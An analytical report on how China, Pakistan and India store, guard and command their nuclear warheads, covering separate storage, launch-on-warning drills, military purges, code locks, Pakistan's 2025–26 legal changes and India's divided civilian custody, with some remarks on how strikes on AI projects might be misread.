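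Whether China stores warheads apart from missiles is most uncertain for its submarines. It has six, all of the Type 094 class. The Pentagon has reported "near-continuous" deterrence patrols since 2021, and some US officials have privately said that boats on patrol carry warheads, though no official has said so publicly. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed four of the boats at their base on Hainan island and the other two at a shipyard, so none was on patrol that day. In July 2025 Chinese state television broadcast a sailor on a patrol promising that his unit would fire "without hesitation" if ordered, but the broadcast did not reveal whether the missiles on board had warheads. American, Japanese, Australian and British forces reportedly try to track the boats as if they were fully armed, which is a sensible precaution but not evidence that they are.

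In 2025 Kristensen and colleagues wrote that China was thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. The 2026 edition adds that China may fit warheads to missiles for some exercises and submarine patrols. Satellite images show the silos, tunnels and submarines, but no published image shows a warhead on a missile in peacetime. Separate storage still seems to be China's normal practice, perhaps with a few new exceptions.

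### Early warning counterstrike

"Early warning counterstrike" is the American translation of a Chinese term for launch on warning. The Pentagon judged in December 2025 that China had probably made progress towards this capability in 2024 and would keep training for it for the rest of the decade.

Satellites would give the first warning. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China probably launched two more of these satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and Kristensen and colleagues give a likely total of five. Large ground radars would then confirm the attack and track it. An American missile takes roughly half an hour to reach China, so the leadership would have perhaps twenty minutes to decide and send an order. It would have less time if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

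In December 2024 the Rocket Force fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China. The Pentagon took this as a sign that China can launch many silo missiles rapidly, as a counterstrike would require. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that nobody had reported the launch publicly before and that the Pentagon had described a similar one in September 2023. Such launches are hard to hide from American satellites, so the claim that this one took place is probably among the firmer ones in the Pentagon's report. But the launch doesn't show whether the missiles in the desert silos have warheads.

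Chinese publications describe the same kind of training. In an exercise in November 2021, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to fire from where they stood. The published account did not specify whether the unit's missiles were nuclear.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control comes close to acknowledging the effort. It lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the things China is improving, and attributes the need for them to American missile defences and nuclear forces. Liang judges that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. Kristensen and colleagues are also cautious, and argue that the silos, satellites and drills might equally be meant to let China disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, without a decision to fire on warning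 alone. They add that Russia and the United States have both silos and satellites, and call the resulting posture stabilising.

It is reasonably well established that the hardware exists and that China is practising with it. Claims about what its leaders intend are inferences, and their intention could differ from one part of the force to another.

Some Chinese writers worry about false alarms. The Jamestown Foundation cites an expert who argued against automated retaliation in the army's newspaper in 2021, pointing to the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. China has had much less time than Russia to learn how its own sensors fail, and a Chinese officer with a new satellite system may not share the scepticism of Petrov and his colleagues.

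### Why separation is getting harder to keep

Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, described a command system that mainly served land-based missiles and had to adapt to mobile launchers, automation, missile submarines and early warning. Several of these changes also make it harder to keep warheads in depots.

Silos are the clearest case. A mobile launcher can hide in a tunnel while it waits for its warhead, but a silo's location is fixed and visible in satellite images. Its missile must either survive the attack in the silo or launch before the attack arrives. If China is counting on launching before the attack arrives, the warheads would have to be on the missiles already, because even with a depot at the edge of the silo field, a crew could not bring out a warhead, open the silo and fit the warhead in twenty minutes.

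China could still wait for a crisis before fitting the warheads to its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that loading them might itself be a signal that China had raised its alert level. That signal would be dangerous to send. The silos are about three kilometres apart, so crews would have to make dozens of trips across open desert in view of foreign satellites, and an enemy already considering a first strike would see that it was about to lose its chance.

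Storing warheads separately delays the launch of solid-fuel missiles more than that of liquid-fuel ones. Crews generally had to fuel China's early liquid-fuel missiles before firing them, which took long enough that they could also fit the warhead with little added delay. A solid-fuel missile is already fueled and can fire within minutes, so waiting for the warhead becomes the longest delay. Kristensen noted in writing about the 2008 white paper that analysts had long assumed China kept warheads off its liquid-fuel missiles but were less sure about the solid-fuel ones.

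If a submarine is to be armed on patrol, it must leave port with its warheads, since nobody can deliver them later. If China keeps the boats unarmed in peacetime, it must load them in port during a crisis, when the port is an obvious target. If it arms them, the navy has custody of nuclear warheads for weeks at a time, on vessels that may be out of contact with Beijing. Kristensen and colleagues write that the Commission has historically been reluctant to hand warheads to the armed services, and that it would need reliable communications with the boats and some way to stop a crew from launching on its own. The question of code locks is therefore more urgent for submarines. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has one warhead for each of the fleet's 72 launch tubes.

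A government that wanted to be able to launch somewhat faster without giving up all its negative control could put warheads on the missiles of one submarine or a few battalions and keep the rest in mountain storage. The 2024 Pentagon passage about a force in two states of readiness and SIPRI's estimate would both be consistent with this. The risk of an unauthorised launch would then depend on a handful of units' procedures, about which outsiders know almost nothing.

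### The purges

In July 2023, after an anti-corruption investigation, Xi removed the Rocket Force's commander, its political commissar and several other senior officers. He replaced the top two with officers from the navy and the air force, which the Pentagon interprets as a preference for loyal outsiders. The Pentagon reports that two Rocket Force commanders, deputy commanders and a leading engineer have been dismissed, and that the anti-corruption campaign may be leading China's leaders to question whether the force is ready.

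The purge then reached the Central Military Commission. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists six current or former members whom Xi has purged since about 2023. They include two former defence ministers, the chief of the Joint Staff Department and two vice chairmen, He Weidong and Zhang Youxia. Only one general was left on the Commission alongside Xi.

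Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that Xi would hand warheads to the military in normal circumstances. This inference about Xi's thinking is sensible, since a leader who doubts his missile commanders has a strong reason to keep their missiles unarmed. But the warheads' custodians at Base 67 are Rocket Force officers too. If the corruption reached them, storing warheads there would leave the weapons with another part of the organisation Xi had just purged. No public evidence suggests that the custodians were corrupt or that anyone mishandled a warhead.

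The investigation may also have made the force more ready. American intelligence found in early 2024 that some silos had lids that did not open properly, which would have prevented an effective launch. That spring Kristensen and colleagues saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen. The covers were too low for loading missiles but suitable for repairing the lids. The Pentagon concluded that the investigation had probably led the Rocket Force to repair its silos, though the scandal may also have given Xi a reason not to put warheads in them.

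The purges also affect who could object to a launch order. If the Commission ever worked as a group in which a vice chairman might question such an order, very few people are left to do so. The purges have changed less if Xi could always decide alone, but his advisers have watched their predecessors disappear and might hesitate to tell him that a warning looked false.

Western media have speculated that Zhang Youxia leaked nuclear data to the United States. *When Loyalty Becomes Liability*, from the Stockholm policy institute ISDP, calls the claim unsubstantiated and finds that it does not fit the official account of his case, which suggests a political dispute more than espionage.

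### Nuclear and conventional missiles in the same force

China's missile force originally had only nuclear weapons. It now also has a large conventional arm, which accounts for most of its recent growth. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* counts 41 launch brigades, up from 22 in 2005. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate about 45, of which roughly 34 have, or are getting, launchers that can fire nuclear missiles.

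The main source of confusion is the DF-26, a truck-mounted missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Its range of about 4,000 kilometres is enough to reach Guam or any part of India. China had 18 launchers in 2018 and now has about 300. Kristensen and colleagues guess that about 100 nuclear warheads are meant for them, so most of the launchers probably have conventional missions. At least one brigade, at Korla in Xinjiang, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions. Some writers describe a "fast switch" that would let crews swap warheads even after loading the missile onto its truck. Kristensen and colleagues are doubtful, because the nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and people.

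An American officer who sees a DF-26 brigade preparing to fire may not be able to tell whether its missiles carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the launch would not reveal it either. The Rocket Force's training also makes conventional and nuclear operations harder to tell apart. According to The Washington Times, the Air Force institute found that brigades practise conventional strikes followed immediately by nuclear counterstrikes, and that the force often stores both kinds of weapon at the same sites.

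China would have a similar problem if someone attacked these units. The United States might bomb DF-26 launchers in a war over Taiwan because their conventional missiles threatened its ships and airfields. Some of the launchers might have a nuclear role, so Chinese leaders could conclude that the United States was trying to destroy China's nuclear forces. SIPRI calls this "entanglement". Chinese officials have privately said that a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces could justify nuclear use, despite the country's public promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

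Storing warheads separately reduces confusion between nuclear and conventional missiles. While the warheads are in the depots, a DF-26 on the road in peacetime is almost certainly conventional, and a foreign intelligence service that can watch the equipment inspection units has some chance of noticing when that changes. In a crisis China would start moving warheads, and observers could no longer assume that a DF-26 was conventional when they most needed to know. Shared storage sites add to the confusion because trucks leaving them could be carrying either nuclear or conventional weapons.

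China is also extending its mix of conventional and nuclear missiles to longer ranges. Erickson (2025) highlights the Pentagon's finding that China has fielded a conventionally armed version of the DF-27, which has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. That range makes it an intercontinental missile, a class that American warning crews have always treated as nuclear.

If a rival struck one of China's AI projects, China would be more likely to respond with conventional missiles than with nuclear ones, and the DF-26 is the obvious choice against an American base in the region. The Americans would have only the few minutes of its flight to judge whether the warhead was conventional. The initial strike could create similar doubt in Beijing, because radar operators watching ballistic missiles approach a data centre near a silo field might not know which of the two was the target.

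## Pakistan's army-run custody and code locks

Most analysts think Pakistan, like China, keeps its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. But Pakistan counts on nuclear weapons to stop an Indian invasion, so it has a stronger reason than China to put warheads on missiles early in a war. The army runs almost every part of the system, and legal changes since November 2025 have put more of it under the army chief.

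*Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Khan, 2019) gives one of the fullest public accounts. Feroz Hassan Khan is a retired brigadier who once handled arms control for the organisation that manages the arsenal. He writes that the organisation tightly controls what Pakistanis say about nuclear matters. His account predates the legal changes, and he hedges on the most important technical points.

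### Who decides and who holds the weapons

The National Command Authority decides on nuclear use. The prime minister chairs it, and its members include the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, finance and the interior, as well as the military chiefs. It has two committees. One, whose deputy chairman is the foreign minister, approves possible responses to an attack and controls the deployment and use of the weapons in a crisis. The other oversees the weapons' development.

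The Strategic Plans Division is the Authority's secretariat. It plans nuclear operations, stores and guards the warheads, controls their movements and would pass on an order to use them. It also manages the budgets and advises on arms control. A three-star army general heads the division, and more than 100 officers from the three services staff it.

The army, navy and air force each have a strategic force command, which trains the crews and maintains the missiles or aircraft. The crews practise with their launchers in their garrisons while the Division keeps the warheads at its storage sites. A missile crew that wanted to fire without orders would therefore need the Division's staff to give it a warhead and, if Khan is right about the locks, a code.

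Pakistan appears to divide custody more sharply than China, whose depot guards and launch crews all seem to belong to the Rocket Force. The division protects better against a rogue missile battery than against the army's leaders, who have authority over the general in charge of the warheads and over most of the missile crews.

The Division has also brought the armed forces' cyber, surveillance and electronic warfare resources under one of its directorates. If a rival attacked a Pakistani computer network, the organisation that holds the warheads would also assess the attack. Its officers might be unusually good at telling an attack on a data centre from one on the nuclear network, but they might also be unusually quick to suspect that the nuclear network was the target.

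In 2012 the military announced a "fully automated" command and control support system. The military said the system gives leaders a continuous picture of their forces and tracks missiles in flight. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the system can launch weapons itself, as the rejected version of Perimeter would have.

### From an informal circle to the 2010 act

Khan writes that the last civilian to fully control the nuclear programme was Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the prime minister whom the army overthrew in 1977. In July 1993 a departing president handed all nuclear matters to the army chief. When Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998, an informal group of political leaders, the army chief and the heads of two scientific organisations still ran nuclear policy.

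The Strategic Plans Division began work in early 1999. General Pervez Musharraf, who seized power that October, announced the National Command Authority in February 2000, but it had no basis in law for nearly eight years. During that time Pakistan was still trying to bring its scientists under control. Loose oversight had allowed one of them, A. Q. Khan, to pass nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

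Musharraf issued the statute, an ordinance of 13 December 2007, when he was giving up command of the army but meant to remain president. It made the president chairman of the Authority and the prime minister vice-chairman, as Dawn's *President to head Command Authority* (2007) reported. The ordinance gave the Authority "complete command and control" over the development and use of nuclear technology, and barred the courts from reviewing its orders. According to Khan, it also let the chairman delegate "all or any" of the Authority's powers to the head of the Strategic Plans Division or to anyone else he thought appropriate. That wording would have let a president lawfully hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a single general.

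Musharraf resigned in August 2008. Parliament turned the ordinance into the National Command Authority Act of 2010, with the prime minister as chairman. Khan reads the act as still allowing the chairman to delegate powers to either the head of the Division or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, the senior officer the Division worked under.

The new chairman did not necessarily have more influence than the old vice-chairman. Khan writes that President Asif Ali Zardari made the national decisions until 2013, even though he no longer belonged to the Authority. Before winning that year's election, Nawaz Sharif's party promised to reform the system, but it did not change it afterward.

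### What the 27th amendment changed

The Gazette of Pakistan's *Twenty seventh Amendment Act, 2025* (2025) amended the constitution to abolish the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs on 27 November 2025. It gave the army chief the additional post of Chief of the Defence Forces. It created a Commander of the National Strategic Command, an army officer whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation. It did not define the nuclear powers of the Chief of the Defence Forces or the Commander.

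The law that followed a day later did not either. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) gives the strategic commander a renewable three-year term and bars the courts from questioning the appointment. It lets the prime minister set the commander's terms and conditions, and the federal government set the army chief's new duties.

Commentators filled the gap in different ways. According to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), the Chief of the Defence Forces has "full command over the Strategic Plans Division". The European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, described the strategic commander as the officer who oversees nuclear command. An Indian newspaper report, The Pioneer's *Pakistan brings in amendment to create new post of Chief of Defence*, said the army chief would appoint the commander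 in consultation with the prime minister. Under the enacted text, the prime minister appoints the commander, but can choose only someone the army chief has recommended.

A bill to amend the 2010 act settles part of this. Both houses passed it on 20 August 2026, leaving only the president's assent, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the army chief throughout the act, backdated to 27 November 2025, so any power the act gave the chairman passes to the army chief. Chatham House's description went further than the law at the time, but the bill brings the law closer to it.

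| Post | What the texts provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | Chairs the Authority and appoints the strategic commander | Whether he could overrule the army chief in practice |
| Army chief and Chief of the Defence Forces | Takes over the abolished chairman's place in the 2010 act and nominates the strategic commander | How much control over the Division he has day to day |
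| Strategic commander | Sits on the Authority | Whether he commands warheads, launchers, both or neither |
| Head of the Strategic Plans Division | No new role | Whether he answers to the strategic commander or directly to the army chief |

The Authority still has four military chiefs as members. Two of them must now come from the army, and one of those two nominates the other.

Field Marshal Asim Munir became the first Chief of the Defence Forces in December 2025. The first strategic commander, General Aamer Raza, was appointed only on 24 July 2026 (The Express Tribune, *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank, appoints him Commander National*, 2026). Nobody held the post for almost eight months, so the Division presumably continued to work much as before.

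A second bill passed on the same day puts a new Defence Forces Headquarters under the army chief. *NA passes National Command Authority, Defence Forces of Pakistan bills*, a report by the state news agency APP, describes him as the prime minister's principal military adviser. The government justified the change by citing the armed forces' performance in the May 2025 fighting with India. According to Abbasi's *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure*, the army chief could issue orders on readiness and would oversee joint operations, while remaining accountable to the prime minister.

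The prime minister would find it hard to dismiss Munir, because the amendment allows the removal of a field marshal only on the grounds and by the procedure that apply to impeaching a president. This protection comes with Munir's rank, so a successor who was an ordinary general would not have it.

None of the new texts lets the army chief order nuclear use on his own authority. But the prime minister would decide on the advice of the army chief, whose officers hold the warheads, and could apparently delegate the decision to him.

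### The reported brakes

The evidence is strongest for separate storage. Pakistani officials have long described it, and Khan writes that Pakistan keeps its forces off alert and undeployed in peacetime. The US Defense Department judged in 2001 that Pakistan probably stored its weapons as components and could assemble them fairly quickly. That judgment came from foreign intelligence rather than Pakistani assurances, but it is about 25 years old and predates Pakistan's Nasr missiles and naval weapons.

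A "disassembled" weapon may be a complete warhead kept in a depot while its missile is in a garrison, or the warhead itself may be in parts, with the nuclear core somewhere else. The difference affects how long the weapon would take to get ready and how useful it would be if stolen. Khan calls storing the essential components separately the surest system, though he does not establish that Pakistan keeps every weapon that way.

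There is much less evidence for a two- or three-person rule. Khan writes that the Division has "most likely" developed one for carrying out an order to use the weapons. This is plausible because the rule needs only staff and written procedures, and every other nuclear state has had reason to adopt something similar. No independent evidence shows whether Pakistani crews follow it, or how many people must take part at each stage.

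Pakistani officials have also said since the 2000s that their warheads have code locks made in Pakistan. According to Khan, technicians probably build codes into a warhead when they assemble it. The weapon would work only after the National Command Authority authorised its use, the Division released the codes and someone entered them. If so, the codes serve much the same purpose as the Russian General Staff's unblocking codes.

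Khan served in the Division, yet he qualifies even this with "likely". Either he didn't know or he didn't feel free to confirm it. He also thinks Pakistan is unlikely to have control technology comparable to that of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

No outsider is known to have examined a Pakistani lock. It could be a switch that a competent technician could bypass in an afternoon, or a device inside the warhead that a laboratory would need weeks to defeat. By the standard of Kennedy's adviser Jerome Wiesner, a simple lock might well stop a deranged individual but be little use against an organised group that had seized the weapon. If the Division sends the codes out with the warheads in a crisis, the lock will still stop a thief, but it won't prevent the unit holding the codes from using the weapons without orders.

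### American help and the missing PALs

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States worried that militants, or officers who sympathised with them, might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help protect the arsenal. The money paid for equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors, and for training Pakistani personnel. This account is second-hand, but it comes from current and former officials of the government that funded the programme.

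According to the same report, the administration debated offering permissive action links (PALs) and decided that legal restrictions prevented it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an obvious obstacle, because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a device before 1967, and the United States has promised not to help any other state make or acquire nuclear weapons. As with China's reported request, helping to fit a modern PAL would also have meant discussing how the warhead works, and a country that trusts its locks may feel freer to deploy its weapons. Both points weaken the argument American lawyers could make that a lock only restrains a weapon.

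Harold Agnew, the physicist who had told the American sentry to shoot the bomb, disagreed. Agnew, who had later run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the newspaper that the United States should share the technology with any country that acquired nuclear weapons.

Pakistan also objected. Its officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off. The suspicion was hard to dispel, because the newest American PALs are designed to disable a weapon after too many wrong codes. To be certain that no other signal could do the same, a buyer would have to understand every part of the device. The Americans would also have learned something about Pakistan's warheads by fitting the locks, and Pakistan was unwilling even to show them where it used the equipment they had supplied.

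So the American help went mainly to guards, fences and training, which protect a warhead while it is in a depot. A code lock matters most after the warhead has left. If Pakistan's locks are weak, the American programme did little to protect warheads outside the depot.

### Why Nasr strains the brakes

For the first few years after the 1998 tests, Pakistan could expect to see a war coming. India's army was slow to mobilise, which left time for diplomacy and for Pakistan to bring warheads out of storage. After the ten-month standoff of 2001–02, Indian planners worked on a faster way to go to war, usually called Cold Start. Indian forces would attack across the border with little or no notice, probably after a terrorist attack, and stop before provoking a nuclear response.

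Pakistan's answer was Nasr, a short-range missile introduced in 2011. Its maximum range is only 60 to 70 km, so its launchers have to be close to the fighting. If the launchers were at the border, an armoured column moving at 15 km an hour would cross their entire range in less than five hours. In that time the Division would have to get warheads out of storage, move them along roads that India might be bombing, fit them to the missiles and deliver an order. Nasr is useful against a surprise attack only if the Division has already done much of this.

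Moving the warheads forward takes them away from the Division's guards and storage sites, and mating them ends the protection that separation gave. The remaining safeguards are the code, the people at the launcher and the link to the capital, which an Indian attack might cut.

Khan writes that the nuclear forces have their own communications to the Division and that conventional field commanders take no part in the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Nasr battery would therefore operate among troops whose general could not order it to fire. This is good negative control in principle, but it could be difficult to maintain if the general's position was about to fall and the battery was the most powerful weapon within reach.

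Fairly few weapons are involved. Hans Kristensen and his colleagues estimated in 2023 that Pakistan had about two dozen Nasr launchers. Pakistan's longer-range missiles can stay well behind the front and do not need to be ready as early.

### Would control loosen in a crisis?

Khalid Kidwai, the retired general who ran the Division for more than a decade, gave the official position in a March 2015 speech at Stanford University, which Khan cites. He said the Division's procedures let the National Command Authority keep control of all weapons in peace, crisis and war. By his account, Pakistan does not plan to delegate control, even of Nasr.

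Vipin Narang, however, has long argued that Pakistan's strategy would require it to relax its negative controls as a war approached, because a threat to use nuclear weapons against an invading army is credible only if the weapons can fire in time. Christopher Clary reached a similar conclusion in a 2005 thesis. Khan adopts the thesis's judgement that, with Indian forces advancing, Pakistan would probably care more about making sure the weapons work than about preventing their misuse.

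Khan describes three things the Authority could do:

| Choice in a crisis | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Send out mated weapons, with partial pre-delegation | They can fire quickly and are harder to destroy | An accident or an unauthorised launch |
| Send out warheads and launchers unmated, and join them on orders | A unit cannot fire by mistake | The order or the parts may not arrive in time |
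| Leave everything in peacetime storage | Control stays firm | India may destroy the weapons or stop fearing them |

He thinks the second is highly unlikely and that the system could tilt towards the first. He uses "partial pre-delegation" to mean that commanders holding the weapons would have standing instructions for what to do if communications failed. He does not say what the instructions would be. They might permit a launch, or order the unit to withdraw or disable the weapon.

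Kidwai and Narang may disagree less than they seem to. A battery with a mated warhead and the code can fire, even if it has orders to wait for the Authority. Kidwai could then be right about who is authorized to launch, and Narang about who is able to.

A good lock would narrow the gap. The Division could send out mated weapons but keep the codes, so the battery could not fire them until it received a short message. The danger would then be that the message never arrived. The quality of Pakistan's locks and when the Division releases the codes therefore matter more than anything in the National Command Authority Act, but outsiders know very little about either.

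Official statements can't settle the matter, because Pakistan wants the United States to believe that no colonel could start a nuclear war and India to worry that one might. Kidwai's assurance served the first aim. Narang's argument is only an inference from strategy, but it does not depend on what Pakistan wants people to think.

Pakistan seems likely to loosen control of its warheads somewhat in a ground war with India, at least for the Nasr batteries. An isolated strike on a Pakistani AI project would not create the same need, since there would be no advancing army to stop. But if Pakistani officers thought the strike was the start of an Indian offensive, they would have the same reasons to send the warheads out.

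### Readiness and the weapons at sea

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Pakistan had about 170 warheads in January 2025 and counted none of them as deployed. These figures, like the institute's figures for China, are an outsider's estimates.

Khan also doubts that Pakistan would adopt launch on warning. Missiles from India would arrive within minutes, and when he wrote, Pakistan's sensors could not reliably provide accurate information in time. He thought Pakistan would most likely launch only on a direct order, which requires the Authority to survive an attack and stay in contact with its forces. Khan reports that Pakistani officials have promised backups and contingency plans for both centralised control and organised pre-delegation. The mention of pre-delegation is in some tension with Kidwai's assurance.

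Sea-based missiles will make separate storage harder still. In 2017 Pakistan tested a naval cruise missile from a submerged platform standing in for a diesel submarine. Khan wrote in 2019 that the navy had not decided whether its boats would patrol continuously or stay in harbour until a crisis. If they stay in harbour, the Division can keep the warheads ashore, but it would have to load them onto the boats in a crisis, as China would.

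To arm the boats on patrol, the Division would have to put its own custodians aboard or trust the crew. It would also need either a lock that worked without regular contact or standing instructions for a captain who heard nothing from home. Pakistan has not disclosed which of these it plans. Khan expects pre-delegation to be especially hard to avoid at sea. Under the legal changes, the strategic commander must be an army officer, even if the navy ends up holding some of the weapons.

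## India's divided custody of warheads and missiles

In Pakistan the army runs almost every part of the nuclear system. India, by contrast, kept complete nuclear weapons away from its armed forces for decades. Two organisations of civilian scientists each held one part of the warheads, and the armed forces held only the missiles and aircraft, so an officer acting without orders had no warhead to fire.

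Verghese Koithara, a retired vice admiral, wrote in *Managing India's Nuclear Forces* (2012) that nobody outside very small official circles really knew how India ran its nuclear operations. Most of what the press printed came from scientists, who often inflated their claims, and serving officers said nothing. Koithara filled the gaps by comparing the limited evidence available with what other nuclear states do, so parts of his account are inference. He also wanted the armed forces to have a larger role.

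### How the parts came together

*Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* (Ramana and Borja, 2019) gives the usual account of who held each part of the arsenal. The Department of Atomic Energy kept the fissile cores, the nuclear material that produces the explosion. Its Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in Mumbai makes all of India's nuclear weapons and kept the early ones in its vaults. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research arm, kept the rest of each warhead. The armed services kept the missiles and aircraft.

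India has not published a procedure for joining the parts, but this division implies roughly the following order:

1. The political leadership decides to ready some weapons and tells all three custodians. Koithara writes that the command channels ran through the two scientific organisations as well as the military, so an order to the services alone would not have produced a warhead.
2. Atomic energy staff take the cores out of storage and bring them to DRDO's assemblies, or the other way round.
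3. Specialists put each core into its assembly, which makes a complete warhead.
4. The services bring up a missile or aircraft, and the warhead goes onto it.
5. The leadership authorises the use of the weapon, and the crew fires it.

Outsiders generally assumed this would take hours. The analyst Ashley Tellis wrote in 2001 that none of the three organisations could launch a weapon on its own, because none had all the components.

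A plot to fire a weapon would therefore have needed people from three organisations, two of them outside the armed forces, whereas a Pakistani missile crew would need help only from the Strategic Plans Division. India's arrangement also made theft less dangerous, because neither a core by itself nor an assembly without its core can produce a nuclear explosion. But most of this protection disappeared once the specialists had finished the third and fourth steps.

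DRDO, one of the research organisations with a custody role, also has an artificial intelligence laboratory in Bengaluru. If a rival broke into that laboratory's network, Indian leaders might suspect that it was trying to reach the warhead custodians, even if the two networks had no connection.

### Why the scientists held them

This system seems to have grown out of the nuclear programme's history rather than being designed from scratch as a safeguard. According to Koithara, the programme was wholly civilian for its first decade and a half. Scientists were already running everything nuclear when China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made Indian leaders think about a bomb. Relations between politicians and the armed forces had been poor since soon after independence, and the military was "not even at the periphery" of the discussions.

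The military was excluded for a long time. Ramana and Borja cite the political scientist Gaurav Kampani, who found that civilians apparently told the military neither how many weapons India had nor how it would use them in a war. Elsewhere, Kampani argues that India could not deliver nuclear weapons reliably and safely until 1994–95. Political leaders also put off giving the military the procedures to operate them until the Kargil war with Pakistan in 1999. So for much of this period, India could hardly have used its nuclear weapons even if custody had not been divided.

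India did at least have a plan in case its leaders were killed. V. S. Arunachalam, a former head of DRDO, told the scholar Stephen Rosen that if a nuclear attack destroyed New Delhi, a certain military commander would open a safe containing a book of instructions and follow them step by step. This resembles pre-delegation, but the commander would still have needed the scientists to bring him a warhead. The book presumably covered that, though Arunachalam did not say so.

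### The Nuclear Command Authority

A statement by the Prime Minister's Office (2003) is still the main official description of who controls the arsenal. It describes a Nuclear Command Authority with two councils. The prime minister chairs the Political Council, "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". The national security adviser, a civilian appointee, chairs the Executive Council, which advises on decisions and carries out the Political Council's orders.

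The statement also announced a commander-in-chief for a new Strategic Forces Command, which would "manage and administer all Strategic Forces". The command gave the armed forces their first permanent nuclear organisation, but the statement did not transfer the warheads to it. Nine years later, Koithara wrote that the atomic energy department and DRDO still had custody of the bombs and warheads.

The 2003 statement names the Political Council's chairman but none of its other members, and does not specify whether they can outvote him. An advisory board's 1999 draft doctrine, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, instead places authority to release the weapons with the prime minister personally, or with "designated successor(s)". The 2003 statement approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation but did not identify anyone in them, so outsiders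 would not know whose order was valid if the prime minister died in an attack.

It is also unclear whom the Strategic Forces Command answers to. Joseph (2003), in *India sets up Strategic Forces Command*, wrote that it would report for the time being to the chairman of the committee of service chiefs. Many Indian writers have since assumed that its operational orders come from the national security adviser. An article in Indian Defence Review questions that assumption and notes that the government's published rules on the division of its business do not mention nuclear command. The difference would matter in a crisis because one chain runs through a military officer and the other through a civilian.

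### Is the delay a defect?

Koithara calls this arrangement a "troika" and writes that no other nuclear state gives its technical establishment a direct part in managing its forces. He thinks this makes India's forces less effective and makes it less clear who is responsible for them.

He also argues that India had practised too little for a crisis. He distinguishes readiness, which means keeping weapons close to firing, from "operationalisation", which means training people and organisations until they can do the job under stress. India had avoided both, he says, partly because its leaders confused them. A force that seldom rehearses moving from peacetime to alert will find the change unfamiliar when war is near, which is when accidents and security lapses are most likely. On this argument, divided custody prevents unauthorised use in peacetime but could make the weapons less safe in a crisis.

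Defenders of divided custody usually argue that India does not need to retaliate quickly. India has promised to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack or a major chemical or biological one. A day's delay would do little to weaken deterrence if the enemy still expected to lose its cities, and it would give India's leaders time to establish who had attacked them.

India can retaliate with a weapon stored in separate parts only if those parts survive a first strike. Suppose, for illustration, that the core, the assembly and the missile for one weapon are in three places, each with an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If those chances are independent, all three survive only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Moving the parts out of their usual stores in a crisis would improve the odds, but would also begin to undo the separation before any attack.

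India's doctrine also requires more than eventual retaliation. The 1999 draft called for a "rapid punitive response", and in its 2003 statement India promised that retaliation would be "massive". India might have to assemble dozens of warheads at once, with civilian teams travelling through a country that had just suffered a nuclear attack. The defence is therefore persuasive for a small, late response, but much less so for the massive retaliation India has promised.

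Shyam Saran, a former diplomat who had chaired the government's advisory board on national security, gave a more reassuring account in a 2013 speech. He said that India regularly drilled for surprise attacks and had made significant progress on communications that could survive a first strike. Saran was well placed to know, but he gave the speech to rebut claims that India's deterrent was not credible, and no outsider has seen the drills.

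### Sealed warheads and canisters

The first threat to the old arrangement was warheads whose cores could not be removed. Koithara wrote in 2012 that India would increasingly have to handle such warheads. The atomic energy department and DRDO can no longer hold one part each, so someone has to hold a complete warhead, which is bulkier to transport and more dangerous to lose. India could still keep the warhead apart from the missile.

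India does not have to store warheads separately from missiles kept in canisters. A canister is a sealed, climate-controlled tube that protects a missile in storage and on the road, and it can also serve as the launch tube. The Federation of American Scientists' *India's Nuclear Arsenal Takes A Big Step Forward* explains that a missile in a canister can have its warhead permanently fitted, which greatly reduces the time needed to launch. India has two types of land-based missile that use canisters. The Agni-V has a range of more than 5,000 km and is meant mainly for use against China. The Agni-P has a range of 1,000 to 2,000 km and may eventually replace two older types that can reach Pakistan.

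Keeping missiles in canisters does not by itself show that India plans to launch on warning, because canisters keep out dust and damp whether or not the missiles carry warheads. Some writers nonetheless infer such a doctrine from them. The Indian strategist Bharat Karnad has described missiles in canisters as "ready-to-fire weapons" that let India launch on warning or even strike first. Ramana and Borja note that launching on warning would also be hard against Pakistan because flight times are short. India reportedly has two Israeli-made Green Pine radars that could help detect incoming missiles.

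According to some reports, India has raised its readiness. Former senior officials have reportedly suggested in interviews that part of the force could now fire "within seconds or minutes" in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) wrote in its review of the arsenal that India appeared to be "pre-mating" some warheads.

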